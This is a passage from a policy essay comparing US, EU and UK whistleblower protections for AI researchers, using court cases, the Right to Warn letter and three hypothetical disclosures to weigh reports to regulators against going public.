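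*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dismissal in which proof was the central problem. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof would suit such a dispute, but the act probably would not apply, because harm to children from a consumer product is unlikely to meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

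### What the legislature cut

As introduced, SB 53 counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks as employees, but the enacted version does not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

The omission matters because developers often hire contractors to attack models and evaluate their safety, as the legal research group LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An outside tester who finds a dangerous ability may therefore have less protection than the employee who receives the finding. A contractor who works full time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

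LawAI has other criticisms. The definition of "covered employee" could include everyone in information security or only a small team working on catastrophic risk. A risk of 49 deaths is below the threshold, as are hundreds of deaths that happen separately. The state can impose a penalty of at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, though an employee can also sue for damages. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. This last problem is the most serious, because a protected report changes little inside the company if the official who receives it cannot act.

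Still, SB 53 opens a second route that avoids most of these limits. Section 1102.5 of the labor code lets any California employee report a suspected breach of law to a government agency, and it bars employers from adopting policies that prevent this. SB 53 added new duties whose suspected breach employees can report this way. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company handles risks from its own internal use of models, including risks from models getting around oversight. No developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

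An engineer who knows that the company does not run the checks promised in its framework can therefore report this under section 1102.5 as an ordinary violation, without having to be a covered employee or predict how many people might die. But section 1102.5 lets employers act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, while SB 53's own whistleblower section has no such exception. The federal immunity for trade secrets should largely make up for this, since the engineer is reporting a suspected violation of law.

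### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. An early draft would have barred developers from preventing employees' reports, but the legislature removed that section before passing the bill. Researchers in New York instead rely on section 740 of the state's labor law, which applies to every industry. It protects people who disclose to a supervisor or public body an activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

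Section 740 is broader than SB 53 because it covers former employees and individual independent contractors, and because the danger does not have to threaten 50 people. LawAI notes that serious harm to one person is enough. But a whistleblower who goes to a public body must normally first make a good-faith effort to notify the employer, so that it has a chance to correct the problem. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and cases where the whistleblower reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. Section 740 protects a person who reports in spite of a pre-clearance rule, but it does not forbid the rule itself.

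Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The state's general whistleblower act, which legislators broadened from January 2025, protects employees who tell a government agency in good faith about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Congress may override part of this state law. The proposed FRONTIER Act would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the lawmakers behind the package (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The June draft from which the bill came would have overridden, for three years, state laws on building AI models. It also contained whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. General laws such as New York's section 740 would have the best chance of surviving because they do not single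 out AI, while SB 53's whistleblower chapter is at much greater risk of being overridden.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced S. 1792, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI, and it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, a broader group than SB 53 covers.

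The bill would protect whistleblowers who report what they reasonably believe to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology, including by theft. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a responsible person inside the company.

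The phrase "substantial and specific danger" has been in federal employment law since the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The Senate committee that worked on the law gave two examples of how specific a report must be. A complaint by an Environmental Protection Agency employee that the agency was failing to protect the environment would be too general. An engineer's report that a nuclear reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be specific enough. In Chambers v. Department of the Interior (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be.

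Those questions are hard to apply to AI risk. A researcher may believe that a catastrophe is possible, enormous and of unknown date, which is strong evidence of seriousness but does little to meet the other criteria. The standard works much better for a defect that a researcher can name, such as a failed test or a missing safeguard. S. 1792 also requires that the company failed to respond appropriately, so a researcher who reports a danger on the day of its discovery could face the argument that the company had not yet had time to respond.

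Under the bill, no agreement, policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, so a developer could not defend a dismissal by showing that the researcher had signed a promise to seek approval first. Whistleblowers would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days, and employers could not force them into arbitration. But the bill has no equivalent of Rule 21F-17, so the government could not fine a company merely for having a promise to seek approval in its contracts, and employees who believed the promise was binding would still stay silent.

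In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked fast passage of two AI safety bills that month. Sayidali and colleagues argued in August that Congress should expand the current federal proposals before passing them. They may be right on substance, but S. 1792 has not become law in more than a year, even in its present form, and a broader bill would give opponents more to object to.

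### Three statements, sent to a regulator

Suppose the researcher from the opening section works on safety at a large developer and sends the three statements confidentially to the right agency instead of publishing them. The table shows when each law would protect the report.

| Law | The essay | The monitoring report | The exploit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 | Not covered | Covered if the company may have misled investors about its monitoring | Covered if the company may have misled investors about the flaw |
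| Trade secret immunity | Not needed, since it contains no secrets | Covers secrets if the report alleges a violation of law | Same |
| Federal contractor statutes | Too general | Covered if the danger is specific, or the company broke the law on a federal contract | Covered if the flaw is a specific danger to the public |
| SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Too general | Covered if the weakness creates a catastrophic risk or breaks the company's published framework | Covered if the flaw could lead to a catastrophe of the listed kinds |
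| New York's section 740 | Too general | Covered if the danger is substantial and specific, usually after notice to the employer | Same |
| S. 1792, if enacted | Too general | Covered if the company has not responded appropriately to a specific danger | Covered if a foreign entity could use the flaw to steal the technology, or if the company ignored a specific danger |

The essay gets the least protection from the laws in the table because it makes a general argument and reports nothing about the employer. It is also the statement an agency needs least, since anyone could have written it from public sources. If the researcher sends it to a legislator to support a bill, California's protection for political activity is a better basis for a claim than any of those laws.

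Whether the law protects the monitoring report depends heavily on how the researcher writes it. "Our monitoring is weak" may describe no violation and no specific danger. "The company promised in its published framework to review every automated change to its security systems, and since March it has reviewed a tenth of them" alleges a breach of SB 53 that any employee may report. Adding that the company told investors the opposite would also make it a matter for the SEC. Researchers rarely know these categories, so a lawyer's advice before the report is very useful, and the trade secret immunity allows them to show a lawyer confidential material for this purpose.

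A report describing an exploit can be among the most valuable to send to an authority, even though it is the most dangerous to publish. Secrecy justifies much less employer control over sending it to an authority than over publishing it. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must weigh security and trade secrets before passing the reports on. Employers can still object that government networks are not perfectly secure and that a researcher may have misunderstood the flaw. Those are good reasons to ask staff to tell the company as well, so that it can start a repair, but they do not justify giving the company a veto, because the report may be about its refusal to make that repair.

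## Warnings to the press and the public

Several US laws protect a researcher who reports a dangerous AI system to the right agency, but they offer much less protection if the agency does nothing and the researcher then tells a newspaper. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people a whistleblower can tell into three groups: the employer, government bodies, and everyone else, including the press. Pre-clearance rules mainly control what workers tell the press and other outsiders, while most US statutes for private employees protect only reports to employers and government.

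### Where American protection stops

Boeing fired two auditors who had given a Seattle newspaper information about the company's weak computer controls. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, arguing that a news story can bring a problem to the attention of Congress or a regulator. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against them because the act protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but does not mention the media.

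Other statutes also don't protect disclosures to the press. The aviation whistleblower law protects workers who take safety concerns to their employer or the federal government, and the federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures to officials and lawyers. California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) have the same limit. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) call the limit in S. 1792 sensible because an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.

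Wilson and colleagues count 44 states that let workers sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but courts have required the worker to identify a specific statute that the employer broke. That rules out suits over most warnings about AI, because little of what worries researchers is illegal. Federal labor law can protect a letter to a newspaper, as it did for the hospital worker in Maine, but only if the letter is about working conditions.

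In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee thought that telling journalists anonymously might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but would have preferred a formal channel. Another believed that going to the government would have breached their confidentiality agreement. That belief was probably wrong for many reports, but it kept the employee from using channels that the law protects.

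### The air marshal who called a reporter

Federal employees are much better protected. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers "any disclosure" that an employee reasonably believes reveals a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and it doesn't limit whom the employee may tell. It makes exceptions for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and for information that an executive order keeps secret for national defense or foreign affairs. The US Supreme Court decided *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015) on the scope of the first exception.

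Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal in Las Vegas who protected passenger flights from hijackers. In late July 2003, the Department of Homeland Security warned of an al Qaeda plot to hijack planes, possibly before the end of the summer, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed every marshal in person. A few days later, the TSA sent MacLean a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. He thought this was dangerous, and also illegal because federal law required marshals on high-risk flights.

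MacLean asked a supervisor, who told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the department's inspector general, where an agent said there was "nothing that could be done". So he told a reporter from MSNBC. Several members of Congress criticized the cancellations after the story appeared, and within 24 hours the TSA put marshals back on the flights.

The agency identified MacLean as the source only after he appeared in disguise on NBC in September 2004 to criticize the marshals' dress code, and coworkers recognized his voice. During the investigation, he admitted disclosing the text message. The TSA fired him in April 2006 for releasing "sensitive security information" without authorization. Its regulations described 18 categories of such information, including details of marshals' deployments, and none of it was classified.

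MacLean did not dispute in the Supreme Court that the regulations prohibited what he had done. He argued that a regulation is not a "law" within the meaning of the act. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed, writing for seven justices:

- Congress wrote "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section but only "law" in the exception, so it probably meant to leave regulations out.
- The other exception requires action by the president, and it would be odd if any agency could create the first one alone.
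- If regulations counted, an agency could escape the act by issuing a regulation that banned whistleblowing.

The government also pointed to a statute providing that the TSA "shall prescribe regulations" against disclosures that the agency decides would harm transportation security. Roberts replied that this statute gave the agency the power to prohibit disclosures but did not itself prohibit anything. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissented on this point. She read "shall" as an order from Congress and argued that Congress cannot be expected to list every document it wants kept secret. She also noted that Congress could avoid this result in future by adding a few words to such statutes.

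On practical grounds, the government argued that secrecy would now depend on the judgment of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees, most of whom would not know why the agency had made a particular decision. Roberts called the concern legitimate but left it to Congress and the president. Congress had already exempted the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies from the act. The ruling came almost nine years after MacLean lost his job, and it left the Merit Systems Protection Board to decide whether his disclosure met the act's other requirements.

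At a federal AI testing agency, the example rule could not by itself defeat a whistleblower's claim, because the agency, not Congress, wrote it. A tester who told a reporter about a specific danger in a developer's monitoring would have a good claim even without approval. The agency's best reply would be the criminal statute that forbids federal employees to release companies' trade secrets without legal authority. Congress did pass that statute, but the tester could argue that it is too general to prohibit the disclosure "specifically". The exploit post could fall under an executive order on secrecy if officials had classified the flaw. The essay is too general for the act to protect, so its writer would have to rely on the First Amendment.

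### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees of private developers have asked for protection close to MacLean's. On June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, 13 people published the "Right to Warn" letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, signed by name, and six signed anonymously, including four who still worked there. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, the only current employee of any developer to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

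It asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
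4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The fourth principle is the most controversial because it covers confidential information, though it is more modest than it looks. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public. A developer could therefore get the first chance to respond by building a process that staff trust. The letter doesn't specify who decides whether the process is adequate or has failed, and a company and a worried employee would seldom agree on either question.

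Wilson and colleagues credit the signatories with OpenAI's removal of its non-disparagement terms, but the company had promised on May 23, before the letter appeared, to remove them. It had also formed a new Safety and Security Committee the week before the letter, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Later changes partly satisfied the letter's principles. Anthropic dropped its own non-disparagement terms, and California now requires large developers to run anonymous internal channels, though these need not reach an independent organization. No major developer appears to have accepted the fourth principle.

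### When EU law lets a worker go public

The EU's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (European Union, 2019), comes much closer to the letter's fourth principle, and it binds private employers through member states' laws. It protects people who learned at work of breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, consumer protection and the security of information systems. A "breach" can be lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they may report to the employer or go straight to an authority. Governments must encourage internal reports where these would work because, as the Council of the EU (2019) put it during the drafting, early internal reports help to resolve risks quickly.

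Under Article 15, a person who goes public keeps this protection in any of the following situations:

- **An earlier report failed.** The person told an authority, with or without telling the employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. A failed report to the employer alone is not enough.
- **The danger is imminent or manifest.** The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may threaten the public interest in this way, for instance because it risks irreversible damage. No earlier report is necessary.
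- **Going to an authority looks unsafe or useless.** The person has reasonable grounds to fear retaliation for an external report, or to think that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company or because someone may destroy the evidence.

A pre-clearance rule has almost no force against a disclosure that meets these conditions. Under Article 24, no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment", including a private arbitration clause agreed before a dispute, can waive or limit the directive's rights. Under Article 21, people who had reasonable grounds to think that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, for defamation or for releasing trade secrets. If they then lose their job, the employer must prove that it had other, justified reasons. National rules on classified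 information still apply, and people who knowingly publish false information face penalties.

Since August 2, 2026, the directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission opened an online reporting tool before then and warned that the protection would start only on that date. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains that, until then, an AI whistleblower had to connect the report to a field the directive already covered, such as privacy. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool's operators tell whistleblowers within 14 working days whether the Commission's AI Office has authority to handle the case.

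The AI Office also gained powers over general-purpose AI models on the same day, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes. The office can demand documents, get access to models, order companies to reduce risks and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A researcher in Paris who wants to skip the office will therefore find it harder to argue that it has no power to act, but could still argue that it is too slow.

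An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but the directive relies on the employment laws of EU countries, which would rarely apply to a dismissal in California.

### Britain's test of reasonableness

The United Kingdom left the EU before the directive's deadline and has its own, older system. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. They cover a worker who discloses information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show, among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The danger does not have to involve a breach of law, so one of the letter's main complaints about whistleblower laws does not apply to the British act.

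The conditions become stricter as the audience widens. Telling the employer is easiest. A worker who tells an official recipient, called a prescribed person, must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. A worker who tells a newspaper must in addition not be acting for personal gain and must meet one of these conditions:

1. They reasonably believe that the employer will punish them if they report to the employer or to a prescribed person.
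2. No prescribed person covers the problem, and they reasonably believe that the employer will probably hide or destroy evidence if told.
3. They have already reported substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.

The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. An employment tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem was and whether it was continuing, what the employer did about any earlier report, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", the worker need not meet any of the three conditions, but the disclosure must still be reasonable.

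Britain has no general AI regulator, so a worker may not know which official recipient, if any, covers a dangerous model. The British rules handle this better than Article 15 because a worker whose report to the employer goes unanswered can then go to the press, with no set waiting period. However, the worker learns whether the disclosure was reasonable only when a tribunal decides.

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between worker and employer that would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure, but the rest of the agreement stays in force. In October 2026, two researchers who had left Google DeepMind in Britain drew attention to contracts that barred staff from criticizing Google for life. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, published the clause and noted that it made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They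 Say Could Silence Criticism*. Section 43J would have voided the clause where it barred such disclosures, but the clause could still have covered criticism that the act does not protect, such as objections to Google's military contracts.

Google told staff on October 30 that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and later said it had removed the lifelong element for new hires. Existing contracts did not change. A current employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and concluded that it must be meant to intimidate. That is one employee's guess about Google's motives, but a void clause can deter people who do not know it is void or cannot afford to test it in court.

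### The three statements in Europe

Neither system gives the essay much protection, because it discloses nothing its author learned at work. British judges require a protected disclosure to contain specific facts, and the essay's general argument about AI risk includes few facts about the employer. Its author still has one advantage over an American at-will worker, because British and most EU employers need a fair reason to dismiss established staff.

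Both systems were designed for statements like the monitoring post. In the EU, the researcher would have to connect the weakness to a rule, such as the AI Act's requirement that providers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks. The researcher could then report to the AI Office and wait three months before publishing, or publish immediately if there were reasonable grounds to fear irreversible damage. In Britain, the post could be protected if the researcher had warned managers, who did nothing, and reasonably believed that the weak monitoring endangered people. Publishing would look more reasonable if the post named the weakness without technical detail that could help attackers.

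The exploit post would probably not be protected in the EU or Britain. EU law protects only disclosures that the person reasonably thought necessary to reveal a breach, and a reader can learn that a flaw exists without instructions for using it. A British tribunal would be unlikely to find it reasonable to publish those instructions before the flaw was fixed. If publication were a crime, for example under computer misuse law, the British act would not apply.

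In Halet v. Luxembourg (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a former employee of the accounting firm PwC who had given a journalist confidential tax documents of the firm's clients. Luxembourg's courts had fined him €1,000. The human rights court held that the fine violated his freedom of expression because the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm to his private employer. PwC had also dismissed him, and an American court would not have applied the First Amendment to that decision.

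### Evaluators under contract

Outside evaluators test models for developers and are often the only independent people who have seen the evidence. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that evaluators are the best placed to oversee models because they lack the conflicts of interest that company staff have. But legislators removed evaluators' protection from SB 53 shortly before it passed. A nondisclosure agreement can therefore stop an evaluator from taking a concern to the developer's board, a regulator or the public, even when mass harm is imminent. Other laws might make parts of such an agreement unenforceable, particularly for reports of lawbreaking, so these agreements do not always restrict evaluators as much as Ganz and Koch suggest.

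Companies had pressed the bill's sponsor to limit its reach. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that developers were worried about bad publicity and trade secrets, and that the more people the bill protected, the more might misuse that protection. That is a reasonable objection to covering everyone who ever handles a model, but a weaker reason to leave out a few specialist firms whose job is to find dangers.

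The EU directive covers outside evaluators because it applies to self-employed people and to anyone working for a contractor, and the breach can be in an organization they deal with through work. It also protects a whistleblower's own firm, so a developer may not cancel the evaluator's contract in retaliation. British law protects evaluators less. Section 43J covers agreements between workers and their employers, but the main confidentiality agreement is usually between the evaluation firm and the developer, and a tribunal must consider any breach of that agreement when deciding whether a disclosure was reasonable.

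Evaluators who lack legal protection can try to negotiate for it. Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo say publicly that OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The clause is useful, but a developer can decline to offer it to the next evaluator, and an evaluator that depends on access to models has limited power to insist.

### Should there be a general right to go public?

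The main argument for a general right is that officials may lack the power or the knowledge to act. Ganz and Koch report that in a survey of staff at leading AI developers by AIWI, which Koch founded, every respondent was either "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't give the number of respondents, and people worried enough to answer such a survey may be unusually pessimistic. MacLean's experience is better evidence. He used both official channels without success, while a news story changed the policy in a day.

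Speed is another reason to go public. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that events are moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for governments, so staff must sometimes object in public. A three-month wait for feedback is short for a regulator, but a developer can release a new model within that time. Publicity also lets witnesses find each other. Wilson and colleagues write that after the Boeing whistleblower Joshua Dean died, ten more employees who had been unaware of one another went public with concerns.

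The argument for warning officials before the press is strongest for security flaws. A regulator can keep the details of a flaw from attackers, who could read them in a newspaper. MacLean's warning carried this risk, because anyone planning a hijacking could read that marshals had left long flights. The warning turned out well because the agency reversed itself within a day. A developer that cannot fix its monitoring that quickly would be exposed for longer.

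Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to most warnings. Wilson and colleagues favor whistleblower protection but would still forbid disclosing trade secrets to the public. But they point out that the result of a safety test, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be a trade secret even if the method is, so a researcher can often publish the finding and keep the method private.

Mistaken warnings are harder to deal with. An engineer may see that one safeguard is missing without knowing that another team has added a better one. The government made this argument about TSA staff. A false warning can drive away a company's customers, and repeated false warnings would make the public ignore true ones. An official who receives a warning can ask the company for its side before acting. But the company can also respond to a public warning, and it usually has more lawyers and press officers than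 the employee does.

The case for warning the public directly depends largely on whether an official who receives the warning could act on it. It is now more plausible that EU officials could, which supports the directive's preference for going to an authority first. In the United States, officials still have little power over a danger that breaks no law. American researchers therefore have a stronger case than European ones for going straight to the public, but weaker legal protection if they do. A right on Britain's model, with an earlier report to the employer and a test of reasonableness, would suit them better than an unconditional right, because it would protect the monitoring post without excusing the exploit post.

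### Approval for a few subjects and a few days

Employers might accept a compromise in which workers need approval only for narrow categories of information, and only for a short time. The redrafted example rule does this with a short list of restricted information and a deadline of five working days. Under it, the worker could publish the monitoring post immediately, unless the developer added gaps in its monitoring to the list.

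That added category is the hard case, as MacLean's story shows. The TSA's ban on revealing air marshal deployments was narrow and clear and had an obvious security purpose, but it covered exactly the information the public needed. The missions were cancelled for only a few days, so a five-working-day review might have ended after most of the danger had passed.

Three additions would make the compromise safer:

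- **An emergency exception.** Workers could publish without waiting if they reasonably believed that harm was imminent, as Article 15 allows.
- **An immediate general version.** Workers could publish a warning without the restricted details while the reviewer considered the rest. The government itself said that the law did not require the TSA to stop an employee from revealing that marshals would be absent from important flights, as long as the employee did not name the flights.
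- **An independent reviewer.** Someone outside the criticized team would decide, so that the manager responsible for weak monitoring could not hold up a post about it.

In Britain and the EU, even this rule could not restrict disclosures that met the conditions for legal protection, and a careful employer would say so in the text. In the United States, a private developer would be free to adopt the rule or not. Staff would also need a written promise that the company will not punish them for statements outside the restricted categories. Without one, an at-will researcher could be fired for publishing an essay without review, even if the rule allowed it.
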